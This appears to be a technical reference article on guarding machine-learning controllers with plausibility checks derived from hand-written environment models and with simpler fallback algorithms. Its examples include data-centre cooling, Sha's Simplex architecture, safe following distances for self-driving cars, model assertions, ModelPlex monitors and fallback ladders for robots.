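# Checking machine-learning outputs against a built-in model of the environment, and falling back when they fail

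## What the design consists of and when it can be used

A machine-learning model can give thousands of good outputs and then one that contradicts simple facts about its surroundings. For example, a car's perception software might report a pedestrian moving at 90 metres per second. One safeguard is to write the simple facts down, test every output against them with ordinary software, and let a simpler program decide whenever an output fails the test. Aircraft engineers used a similar safeguard for complicated flight software long before today's learned models. It suits both because nobody can fully verify either in advance.

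The design has four parts. The *primary model* is the capable learned model, whose outputs the system uses unless a check rejects them. The *environment model* is a coarse, hand-written description of what can happen in the system's surroundings, from which engineers derive tests called *plausibility checks*. The *fallback* takes over when a check fails. It might be a simpler algorithm, a table of precomputed answers, an earlier version of the learned model or a safe stop. The *switch* is a small piece of ordinary code that passes on either the primary model's output or the fallback's.

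### One decision, step by step

One example is the cooling of a data centre, a building full of servers that turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The primary model is a learned controller that reads the sensors every few minutes, predicts the air temperature and power use that many possible settings would produce, and picks the setting that uses the least power while keeping the servers cool. The environment model contains a single rule, that the air in the server hall cannot get ten degrees colder within a minute, because the air, racks and walls store too much heat. The fallback is an ordinary thermostat program, which cools harder above a target temperature and eases off below it.

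Suppose the hall is at 27°C and the target is 24°C. The controller proposes shutting down a chiller and predicts that the temperature will be 15°C one minute later. The check calculates a fall of twelve degrees, which is impossible in that time, and rejects the output. A bug, a bad sensor or an unfamiliar situation could have produced the forecast, but the check doesn't need to identify the cause, because a proposal based on an impossible forecast can't be trusted. The switch drops the proposal and passes on the thermostat program's command, which is to keep the chiller running. The plant may use more electricity than necessary for a few minutes, but the servers stay cool.

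The check did not calculate what the temperature would be, so it would have accepted a wrong forecast of 22°C from the controller. A coarse environment model catches only large errors, so its value depends on how many of the dangerous errors are large.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a similar system in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud received a snapshot from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The software discarded actions that broke the operators' safety constraints and sent the best remaining ones to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the learned controller still violated a constraint, the system moved automatically to a neutral state,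 and the site's older rules and heuristics were available as backup. The reason not to run the thermostat program all the time is that a learned controller can save substantial energy. Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of around 30 percent, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites 14 to 21 percent for a more recent learned controller in a production data centre.

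Constraints of this kind mostly limit what the plant is allowed to do, whereas the ten-degree rule concerns what can physically happen in its surroundings. Practical systems mix the two. In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) used both to screen suggested cooling settings for the Frontier supercomputer. One test uses the physical fact that a facility's total power divided by the power of its computers cannot be less than one, so any forecast below one is wrong. Others are operating limits, such as a maximum temperature for the supplied coolant and a minimum flow in each loop of 90 percent of the existing flow. They replayed a year of past records and did not control the live plant, so their work shows how to write such tests but not how the tests perform in service.

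The ten-degree rule can also check the learned controller's inputs. While preparing a learned controller for the chillers of two large sites, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues found sensors with physically implausible readings, sudden jumps and values that never changed (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). If the fallback is a thermostat program that reads the same faulty sensor, it will go wrong too. The small cooling system in *Machine-Learning-Assisted Hybrid Cooling of a Raspberry Pi 5* (2026) avoids this problem. If the temperature reading is invalid, its controller ignores the learned prediction and runs the fan at maximum, which requires no temperature reading.

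### Sha's Simplex architecture

The design goes back to a 2001 article in *IEEE Software*, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Sha had been working on the problem since at least 1995, when he, Rajkumar and Gagliardi addressed dependable control software in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*.

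*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a 2008 position paper by Sha, explains the idea with a sorting example. An engineer has a slow sorting program, Bubble Sort, that has been proved correct, and a fast one that nobody has managed to verify. The fast program runs first, behind an interface that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A test then goes through the list once to check whether it is in order. If the list fails the test, or the fast program exceeds a time limit, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The combined system always delivers a correctly sorted list, whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that this guarantee would hold even if a person took the fast program's place.

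Sorting is an easy case, because a program can quickly tell whether a finished list is in order. It is harder to tell whether a command to a chiller or an aircraft's rudder is the right one. Sha proposed a weaker check, which is whether the command would leave the system in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe. This reference calls such a state *recoverable*. The system rejects any command that might lead out of the recoverable states and carries out the rest, without knowing whether better commands existed. Sha named this arrangement the Simplex architecture. His example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. While the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of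 flight conditions in which the secondary one can stabilise it.

The safety argument rests on the simple part, so nobody has to prove the complex part correct. Engineers still have to prove other properties, but these are feasible to prove. According to Sha, they must show that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, that the simple part always gets to run in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the designers have assumed. In the data centre, for example, a crash of the learned controller must not stop the thermostat program.

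The design was intended partly for learned models from early on. According to Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 article, Sha divided a control system into a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one, which was the place for hard-to-verify technology such as neural networks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose the same structure for vehicles and robots that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots and image-understanding systems. They distinguish a model's capability from its authority. The model may propose any action, but its proposals are carried out only while independent conditions hold. The safe controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, so it does not need to match the model's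 abilities.

An alternative is to train the primary model to follow the rules by penalising it for each violation. This makes violations rarer, but *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of methods for controlling heating and cooling in buildings, notes that such penalties do not guarantee that every decision follows the rules. A check outside the model, by contrast, blocks every violation it can recognise.

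### Confidence reports, circuit breakers and rollback

Many learned models can estimate the confidence of an output, and a system could switch to the fallback whenever the estimate is low. This estimate comes from the learned model itself, so if the model represents its situation incorrectly, it may assign high confidence to a wrong output. A plausibility check instead uses an environment model supplied by people who know the surroundings. Gamble and Gao's system eliminated low-confidence actions and separately tested the remaining ones against the operators' constraints.

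The controller that Luo and colleagues built had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, such as the permitted range of a chiller's temperature setting. Software could test these directly and so guarantee that they were met. The controller also had to respect 24 constraints on later sensor readings, which it had to forecast. Ten neural networks each made a forecast, and the controller discarded an action if the average forecast plus one standard deviation crossed the limit, so disagreement between the networks made it more cautious. But as Luo and colleagues acknowledged, the procedure works only if the forecasts are correct, and ten networks trained on the same data can agree on the same mistake. *RADICS*, a 2021 proposal by Wheatman, Chen and colleagues for supervising learned controllers, likewise uses confidence to switch to the fallback earlier, but keeps an independent monitor of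 the system's actual state because confidence alone cannot keep a system safe.

A circuit breaker stops a system when some quantity passes a limit. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, gives the example of financial markets, where trading limits cap how far a price may move. Such limits are easy to install because they require no model of how the system works, but for the same reason Manheim considers their assurance much weaker than that of a safety envelope built on known dynamics. A breaker also provides no replacement for the system it stops, so it works as a fallback only where stopping is safe. A market can pause for a while, but the servers in a data centre keep producing heat after the controller stops, so something must keep cooling them.

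Rollback replaces a model with an earlier version for all requests, usually after a period of poor performance. Falling back applies to a single decision, and the primary model may make the next one. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, makes this distinction and lists a physically impossible output among the triggers for falling back. It also advises writing the switching logic in traditional software so that its behaviour is predictable and auditable. Rollback and fallback work together, since increasingly frequent fallbacks are a sign that the primary model needs replacing. An earlier version of the model can serve as the replacement or as the fallback.

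### The conditions for use

The design requires that someone can write down facts that dangerous outputs violate, which is harder than writing down facts that are true. If the harmful outputs are all physically possible, the checks are useless even when every fact about heat and air is correct. For example, a controller that keeps the hall three degrees too warm for a whole summer shortens the life of the servers without breaking the ten-degree rule.

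Even experts find it hard to list every unacceptable situation in advance. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues had great difficulty doing so, though they could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable. Some of the constraints they wrote conflicted, so sometimes no permitted action was left and the older rule-based program had to take over. Others were too strict and barred the learned controller from actions that the rule-based program itself sometimes took. The team loosened them case by case, and the learned controller went on to use about 9 percent less energy than the rule-based program at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Zheng and colleagues list writing such specifications first among the field's open problems.

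The design also needs a tolerable fallback. Wheatman and colleagues prefer an algorithm with a proof of safety, but they accept whatever method is already in use if its level of risk is acceptable. Almost every building already has such a method for cooling, though it is wasteful. According to the review of building control mentioned above, thermostats and fixed schedules, with their conservative margins, tend to overcool in mild weather.

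Finally, there must be time to switch to the fallback. Suppose that the server hall takes fifteen minutes without adequate cooling to reach a harmful temperature, and that the thermostat program needs five minutes to restore the cooling. The switch must then happen within ten minutes, and a controller that decides every five minutes can make two bad decisions before it is too late. Some decisions take longer to reverse than others. At the sites that Luo and colleagues controlled, a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so switching one off committed the plant for much longer than changing a water temperature. They used hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run, mainly because the learned model had trouble predicting so far ahead. This division also helps with safety, because it leaves the learned model only the decisions that the plant can soon reverse.

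Wheatman and colleagues turn this into a strict condition that no single decision may lead to total failure. If one could, the safe algorithm would have to be in charge all the time, and the learned controller would be pointless. They conclude that the condition probably rules out self-driving cars. Their own test, a simulated two-by-two grid of road junctions, easily meets it. The fallback was a fixed timer, and the learned traffic-light controller was trained on 500 vehicles an hour from each of eight incoming roads. On that traffic, the learned controller moved cars about 10 percent faster than the timer. They then cut the flow on seven of the roads to 100 vehicles an hour for five minutes. This should have made the task easier, but the learned controller's average speed fell to 3.42 metres per second, against 5.90 for the timer. A monitor that handed over to the timer when traffic became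 too slow raised the average speed to 4.66, and a further monitor that looked ahead raised it to 5.06.

Over the whole run of about 42 simulated minutes, the full combination averaged 5.94 metres per second, faster than both the timer (5.65) and the learned controller alone (5.53). During the disturbance it was still slower than the timer, although Wheatman and colleagues expect such a system to do at least as well as its fallback in the worst case. Detection takes time, and traffic had already slowed when the timer took over. The test covers only one disturbance, chosen because the learned controller was known to handle it badly. It also does not support using confidence estimates, because the look-ahead monitor simulated the coming traffic from recent inflows and did not use the learned controller's certainty.

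RADICS excludes systems in which one decision can kill, because its monitor observes the state of the whole system after decisions have taken effect. A check that tests every output before it takes effect can stop a fatal command, so it could be considered for such systems. A home-heating trial, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Residential HVAC* (2025), used a very simple check of this kind, a fixed rule that blocked any temperature setting below 17°C that the learned controller proposed.

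Checking in advance has other requirements. The check must finish before the command is due, a safe fallback action must be available at that moment, and, most importantly, the check must recognise every fatal output from the output itself and what the system knows at the time. A *miss*, meaning a dangerous output that the check passes, reduces speed somewhat in the traffic grid until the monitor checks again, but in a car it may kill someone. Some dangerous errors also give the check nothing to reject. A perception model that overlooks a pedestrian altogether reports no impossible speed, and Zheng and colleagues point out that all later reasoning can then be formally correct about a scene that is wrong. The condition set by Wheatman and colleagues still applies to such errors, however early the check runs.

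## Writing the environment model and the checks

A plausibility check can test a learned model's inputs, its intermediate estimates or its final output. In a self-driving car, these are the sensor readings, an estimate such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, walking left", and the command to the brakes and steering. A failed check on a reading or an estimate shows roughly where the fault lies. A check on the command can stop errors from any earlier stage, but only if it has reliable information about the car's surroundings.

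### Six kinds of fact

The simplest fact to write down is the range of values a quantity can take. A car's outdoor thermometer must be wrong if it reads 200°C, so the software can discard the reading at the input. Some climate models with learned components also use ranges, called bounding boxes.

A rate-of-change check compares two values of the same quantity at different times. The ten-degree rule for the server hall and a maximum speed for pedestrians are both checks of this kind. The pedestrian check acts on an intermediate estimate, because the software must first recognise a pedestrian and work out where they are.

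Persistence means that solid objects do not vanish. If a detector finds a car in one frame of a video and again two frames later, but not in the frame between, it almost certainly missed the car in the middle frame. This check also applies to intermediate estimates.

Conservation laws relate several quantities to one another. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives the example of a water tank, where the new level must equal the old level plus the net inflow multiplied by the time elapsed. A check on the input can compare each new level reading with the level calculated from the previous reading and the known flow.

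Comparing sensors can reveal an object that one of them missed. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) give a short function for a car with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Separate learned models draw boxes around the objects that each sensor detects, and the function counts the lidar boxes that overlap no camera box. It checks intermediate estimates and can catch a pedestrian whom the camera model missed, which a speed limit cannot do. It misses objects that only the camera detects unless the engineer adds the reverse comparison, and neither comparison catches an object that both sensors miss.

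Legal rules usually apply to the final action. For example, a car must not drive on while a pedestrian is in its path. Legal rules also vary by place. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, notes that Massachusetts allows right turns at a red light, but that most intersections around Boston ban them.

### A pedestrian who jumps nine metres

Suppose a tracker, the software that links detections of the same object over time, places a pedestrian 9 metres from where it placed them 0.1 seconds earlier. The implied speed is 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90 metres per second. The environment model limits pedestrians to 12 metres per second, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters, so the check rejects the estimate.

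A practical check must also allow for measurement error. A person running at 12 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.1 seconds. If each measured position can be wrong by half a metre, two measurements of a real sprinter can be 2.2 metres apart, which looks like 22 metres per second. The check should therefore reject only jumps of more than 2.2 metres. Over a full second, the same error raises the limit only from 12 metres to 13, so using a longer interval makes the check more precise but delays the result.

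The failed check does not show which of the two positions is wrong. The tracker may have confused two people who are both there, so deleting the new detection could remove a real pedestrian. It is safer to treat both positions as occupied until further readings show whether they are. The speed may also be right and the label wrong, since a cyclist going downhill can exceed 12 metres per second.

### How far to stay behind another car

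Few people would dispute the limit on a pedestrian's speed. But driving also requires assumptions about what other people will do, such as how hard the car in front might brake, and these do not follow from physics alone.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of such assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They wrote formulas for one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent every other car from hitting it, the aim is that a self-driving car should never cause an accident and should be able to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

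One of the rules is not to hit someone from behind. The worst case considered is that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can, while the car behind is still accelerating. After its response time, the car behind brakes with at least a stated force until it stops. The minimum distance *d* that avoids a collision is:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*₁) − *v*₂² / (2*b*₂)

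If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The symbols are:

- *v*₁ and *v*₂, the speeds of the car behind and the car in front
- *ρ*, the response time of the car behind
- *a*, the most that the car behind may accelerate during the response time
- *b*₁, the least that the car behind will brake afterwards
- *b*₂, the most that the car in front will brake

The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it brakes. The third is the distance it then needs to stop from its new, higher speed, and the fourth subtracts the braking distance of the car in front.

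Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b*₁ is 4 m/s² and *b*₂ is 8 m/s². The first three terms are 10, 0.25 and 55.125 metres, and the last, which is subtracted, is 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 40.4 metres. If the engineer instead assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the last term grows to 33.3 metres and the minimum distance falls to 32.0 metres. A car following at 35 metres fails the check under the first assumption and passes under the second.

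If the lower constant is wrong and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², a car following 32.0 metres behind hits it at about 8 metres per second, or 29 km/h, in the worst case the formula allows for. If an engineer instead assumes that the car in front can stop instantly, the last term disappears and the minimum distance is 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which does not allow traffic to flow normally. They want regulators to set the constants, with different values for wet or icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which puts these rules into formal logic, describes the line they draw between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

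To use the formula as a check, the software computes the minimum distance continuously and restricts the final action when the gap becomes too small. The car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b*₁ or more for as long as the gap remains unsafe. If the car has stopped, it must not start again until the gap is safe. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on the acceleration, and the lowest limit satisfies all of them, so the calculation stays simple in heavy traffic.

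Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the car in front neither reverses nor brakes harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a proof for driving along the lane and verifies every step with a program called a theorem prover. Both proofs take the constants as given, so they don't help an engineer choose them.

### Model assertions

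Engineers can also derive checks from the mistakes that a model is known to make. Kang and colleagues did this with model assertions, named after the assertions that programmers use to test ordinary software. A model assertion is a small function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number above zero if something looks wrong, and zero otherwise.

They wrote six assertions for four tasks. In street video, the first flags vehicles that flicker out of view and back, the second flags vehicles that appear only briefly, and the third flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily. The fourth checks that the lidar and camera agree in recordings from a self-driving car. The fifth checks that a face that stays in the same place during a television news scene keeps the same identity, gender and hair colour. The sixth flags heart recordings whose classification changes and then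 changes back within 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

None of the six assertions needed more than 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues checked 50 random alarms from each to see whether the model had made a mistake. It had made one in 88 percent of the alarms about vehicles that appeared briefly, 96 percent of those about flickering and 98 percent of those about disagreement between sensors. For the other three assertions, it had made a mistake in all 50, although with a sample of that size the true share of false alarms could still be up to about 6 percent. Errors in the helper software that matched boxes from frame to frame caused the remaining alarms about flickering and brief appearances. If such an alarm triggered a fallback, the system would discard a correct detection.

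Some of the errors in the street video had higher confidence scores than about 94 percent of the detector's boxes. A system that used the fallback only at low confidence would have accepted them. The test does not measure how many errors the checks missed, because the sample contained only outputs that had raised an alarm.

Timing also limits these checks. The flicker assertion raises its alarm only after the vehicle has reappeared, when a self-driving car may already have acted on the gap in detection. It also needs frequent images, so Kang and colleagues left it out of the self-driving test, whose recordings had only two frames per second. The assertion is more useful for finding training examples. Kang and colleagues trained the street-video detector on 1,000 further frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion, using labels that software had corrected automatically. The detector's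 score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100. After such training, though, fewer alarms do not necessarily mean that every kind of error has become rarer, because the assertion may be unable to detect the errors that remain.

### Reasonableness monitors

Kang and colleagues wrote separate checks for each task. Leilani Gilpin tried to derive more general ones from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts that links words by relations such as "is a". Gilpin's reasonableness monitors use it to judge short scene descriptions like those a learned vision system might produce.

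Given the description "a mailbox crosses the street", the monitor splits it into an actor, an action and an object, and assigns the verb to one of five basic physical actions, such as moving, grasping or eating. It then looks up the actor in ConceptNet to check whether it belongs to a broad category such as person, animal, plant, vehicle or object. The monitor rejects the description because an object cannot move by itself, and gives that reason. If the description adds "in a hurricane", the monitor accepts it, because a storm can push a mailbox across a street.

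Gilpin wrote 100 test descriptions, half of them reasonable, and the monitor misjudged 18, rejecting ten reasonable ones and accepting eight unreasonable ones. The software that splits up the sentences caused four of the errors, and ConceptNet caused the other 14. The monitor accepted a description of a hamburger crossing the street because ConceptNet contained the links "hamburger is a food" and "food is an animal", and animals can move by themselves. The reasoning was valid, but the second link was false. Anyone who takes an environment model from a large public database also inherits its errors, and a whole database is much harder to inspect than a dozen hand-written limits.

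A second version judged driving plans. A script extracted 221 candidate rules from the Massachusetts driving handbook, and Gilpin reduced them to 90. In *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, Gilpin (2019) reported that the monitor judged all 24 test cases correctly. The cases combined four traffic-light states, three car motions and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. Gilpin acknowledged that the rules could cover every case because there were so few combinations, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on real roads. Gilpin had not been able to test it on a deployed system.

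In the same work, 100 people rated how convincing the monitor's explanations were, giving an average of 3.94 out of 5. The ratings do not measure whether the explanations are correct, and the explanation about the hamburger reads as smoothly as the others.

Gilpin also recognised the more basic limit that a monitor given only an image's caption has no grounds to reject a reasonable description of the wrong scene. Image-captioning systems often produce such captions.

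### Asking a language model

Some dangers are hard to express as a limit or a rule. For example, an air taxi may locate its landing pad accurately and with high confidence while the building underneath is on fire. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to recognise such situations. These models contain far more everyday knowledge than ConceptNet, but they are slow, so the check has two stages.

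In the first stage, software describes the camera image in a short text, and a small language model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The system compares the new embedding with stored ones from earlier, uneventful operation. If even the closest stored embedding is too far from the new one, the system treats the scene as unusual. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 percent of the stored scenes would pass, so the system also treats about one ordinary scene in twenty as unusual.

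Unusual scenes are often harmless, so in the second stage a larger language model reads the description and a list of possible responses, and decides whether the vehicle should carry on or use a fallback. The researchers tested this stage on written descriptions of scenes that an air taxi might encounter:

| Language model | Hazardous scenes in which it chose a fallback | Harmless scenes in which it chose a fallback |
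|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering at once | 97% | 54% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |

The smallest of these models did little better than a coin toss. All of them are several generations old and far less capable than current models, so their error rates are a poor guide to how well a language model would do today.

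In timing tests for a small drone, GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average to reason to an answer, whereas the small embedding model took about 0.03 seconds. Sinha and colleagues therefore designed the flight controller to keep several safe landing routes open while it waits for the language model's answer. In 500 simulated scenarios, which assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the landing area the language model had chosen. With a planner that ignored the delay, it did so in 23 percent of them.

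They also proved that the vehicle stays within its physical limits and reaches the chosen area in time, provided that its motion follows the planning model and the language model answers within the assumed delay. The proof does not cover whether the language model chose correctly, and the lack of such a guarantee is the main disadvantage of a learned checker. An engineer can read the 12-metre limit for pedestrians and know exactly which outputs it rejects, but nobody can do this with a language model, so its reliability has to be established by testing, like that of the primary model it checks.

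The two models may also share blind spots. If the vision software misses the fire, the description will not mention it, and the language model will approve the landing however well it reasons. Even with a perfect description, two models that learned from similar data may misjudge the same unfamiliar scene. Either case would be a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault or blind spot makes two supposedly separate parts fail together.

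The harm a wrong answer can do depends on how much authority engineers give the language model. If it can only reject outputs that the hand-written checks accept, its mistakes can cause unnecessary fallbacks but can't remove a protection. In the system of Sinha and colleagues, it can also dismiss an alarm from the first stage, so a wrong answer may let the vehicle continue towards a hazard. A cautious compromise is to let a language model dismiss only alarms that another learned model raised, never those based on physical limits.

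Testing a language model's common sense is difficult too, because the model may have been trained on the answers. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) examined whether language models can stand in for ordinary people in judging what is reasonable, a question courts often face. Across three studies, the models' answers were a useful approximation of lay opinion, but the paper does not rule out that the models had learned some of the original results in training. Any test of a checker on well-known accidents raises the same doubt.

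### Disagreement about common sense

An engineer needs a standard for judging the checker's answers, whether the checker is a database or a language model, but people often disagree about what common sense requires. Stankovic (2026), in *Can (Should) We Incorporate Common Sense Into AI/ML Solutions?*, cites a 2024 study by Whiting and Watts in which agreement was about 80 percent on simple matters such as facts about technology, but fell to nearly 50 percent where human behaviour and social norms were important. Researchers also disagree about what the term "common sense" covers, and *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) found no systematic list of defining features in earlier work.

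These figures support basing checks on physical quantities. Almost everyone will accept that a pedestrian cannot move at 90 metres per second, but many will disagree about whether a car merged too aggressively. If a check enforces one side's view of merging, the other side will regard many of its rejections as false alarms, and engineering cannot settle which side is right.

A rule about behaviour can still be useful if someone with authority fixes it in advance. If regulators choose the constants for the following distance, people may think 40 metres too cautious, but every car must use the same number and engineers can test whether it does. Regulators may also require a larger gap than most drivers keep. Similarly, *The Generative Reasonable Person* distinguishes legal tests that ask what ordinary people think from tests that set a standard regardless of popular opinion, though many tests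 mix the two.

Even uncontroversial facts depend on circumstances. Stankovic gives the example of a system that knows about gravity and concludes that a dropped item will fall quickly. This is wrong if the person is scuba diving or in space, or if the item is a feather. Stankovic argues that adding every constraint one can think of does not scale, and *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) similarly argues that no store of facts, however large, produces generally robust behaviour, because a system must also apply the right fact at the right time. These objections to giving machines general common sense are weaker against a short list of facts for one setting, since a check for cars on public roads can ignore divers and astronauts. But the engineers must then state the setting and make sure the system stays within it.

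### Testing whether the environment model still fits

A check can also fail because the environment model is wrong. A valve may leak, a road may be icier than expected, or the engineers may have simplified the physics too much. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a proof of safety applies to a real machine only to the extent that the mathematical model describes it adequately.

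ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method, tests this while the machine is running. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings and prove that it is safe. Software then derives the tests from the model and proves them correct. There are three kinds of test, which the water tank example illustrates.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow. It now contains 98 litres, and the controller makes a decision at least every 4 seconds. The *controller monitor* tests each decision before it takes effect, because checking only whether the content exceeds 100 litres would detect an overflow too late to prevent it. With 2 litres of space left and up to 4 seconds until the next decision, the inflow must not exceed 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 litres per second. If the learned controller outputs 0.8 litres per second, the total could reach 101.2 litres before the next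 decision, so the monitor rejects the output and a fail-safe action replaces it.

The *model monitor* tests the environment model itself. If the tank contained 90 litres and water flowed in at 0.5 litres per second for 4 seconds, it should now contain 92. A reading of 94 means that the model no longer describes what is happening. The cause could be a stuck valve, a second source of water, a broken sensor or falsified sensor data, and the monitor cannot identify which. The test needs some tolerance, because the model leaves out small effects such as fluctuations in the pipes. If a reading is outside that tolerance, the system has to use its fail-safe action, because the proof of safety no longer applies. Mitsch and Platzer add that frequent violations suggest engineers should revise the model.

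The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, which may be too late. The *prediction monitor* therefore accounts for a limited difference between reality and the model, and checks whether the next state could still be unsafe. If the true inflow can exceed the commanded one by 0.1 litres per second, a command of 0.5 could bring the tank from 98 litres to 100.4, so the monitor would allow at most 0.4. This margin reduces performance somewhat at every decision, and the engineers must choose its size by hand, as with the constants in the following distance.

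A Simplex system, as Sha described it, also tests whether a command is safe, but it relies on its model of the surroundings being right. ModelPlex adds a test of that model during operation. The same idea could apply to the following distance. Whenever the car measures another vehicle braking harder than 8 m/s², an assumption behind the 40.4 metres has failed, and engineers should reconsider the constant even if no collision followed. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes a related test in simulation, with monitors that measure how well the simulated cars agree with the formal model.

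The method needs a model precise enough for a proof, and measurements to compare with it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of what is happening. A model this precise is much easier to write for a tank than for a crowd of pedestrians, whose movements follow no known equation. For pedestrians, an engineer may have only broad limits, such as a maximum speed.

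The fail-safe action also depends on the model. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that it works if reality stays within a known distance of the model, but without such a bound it is only the best available attempt to limit the damage. For example, if the tank is filling because the inlet valve has jammed open, a command to close the valve will not stop the water.

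## Choosing a simpler algorithm to fall back to

A fallback can issue the right command and still fail, as the jammed inlet valve shows. A second valve upstream or a drain in the bottom of the tank would still have worked, so engineers have to choose a fallback with particular failures in mind.

### What a fallback must satisfy

A fallback must be safe to use in the states where the system will need it. Braking protects a warehouse robot with two metres of clear floor ahead, but not one moving at full speed 20 centimetres from a shelf. The primary model must therefore keep the system in states from which the fallback can recover. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), the system carries out only the first part of each planned movement before planning again, and the check rejects a movement unless the robot could still brake safely at the end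 of that part. Engineers must verify the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in the robot's operating range. This verification has limits, because a heavy payload can change the stopping distance.

The fallback also needs enough control over the system to undo what the primary model did, and how much is enough depends on the surroundings. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that one aircraft would always avoid another when the other was slightly slower, at 185 feet per second against 200. But their method cannot guarantee safety when the other aircraft can manoeuvre as well or better, because that aircraft could chase the first into a collision. A better fallback would not remove this problem, so engineers have to state the other aircraft's limits as an assumption.

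The fallback must not depend on the part that failed. In Zhong and colleagues' design, a learned model that ranks possible movements can run on a nearby server. They found that 0.4 percent of decisions took too long when the robot used the server. The check and the braking program contain no learned parameters and run on the robot itself, so they still work when the connection drops. But they rely on a map of free space built from the robot's sensors. If the depth sensor misses a glass door, the check will accept a movement through it, and the learned model may make the same mistake.

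Finally, engineers should run the fallback regularly to check that it still works. Suppose technicians replace a chiller in the data centre and update the learned controller but forget the thermostat program. The thermostat program now sends commands that the new chiller does not respond to, and nobody notices until the learned controller fails. Running the thermostat program for an hour each week would reveal the fault while the learned controller can still take over, although cooling would be less efficient during that hour.

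### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and it is usually safe for a wheeled robot in a warehouse. But an aeroplane needs forward speed to stay in the air, so its fallback has to keep flying it, as the Boeing 777's secondary controller does.

A car can stop, but a stationary car in a live lane is a hazard to drivers behind it. With the constants used earlier for the following distance, a driver at 20 metres per second needs up to 65.4 metres to stop for a stationary car. If a bend hides the car until the driver is 50 metres away, the driver could hit it at about 11 metres per second, or 40 km/h.

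Driving on slowly and pulling over onto the hard shoulder is often safer than braking in the lane. But this requires a fallback that can steer, find the edge of the road and avoid other traffic, such as a rule-based driving planner. Such a program is harder to verify than a command to brake, and it needs working sensors. If the cameras have failed, braking in the lane may be the only option.

### A ladder of fallbacks

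Because no single fallback suits every failure, designers can arrange several in order. Zhong and colleagues define a ladder of four steps for the case where the check rejects every movement that the robot's planning software proposes:

1. **Stop.** The robot carries out the braking manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance.
2. **Recover.** It reverses a short way along its recent path, to the last state in which at least one proposed movement passed the check.
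3. **Replan.** The planning software proposes more movements, with more variety and over a shorter period.
4. **Call a human.** A person takes over by remote control, and the system records what happened for later analysis.

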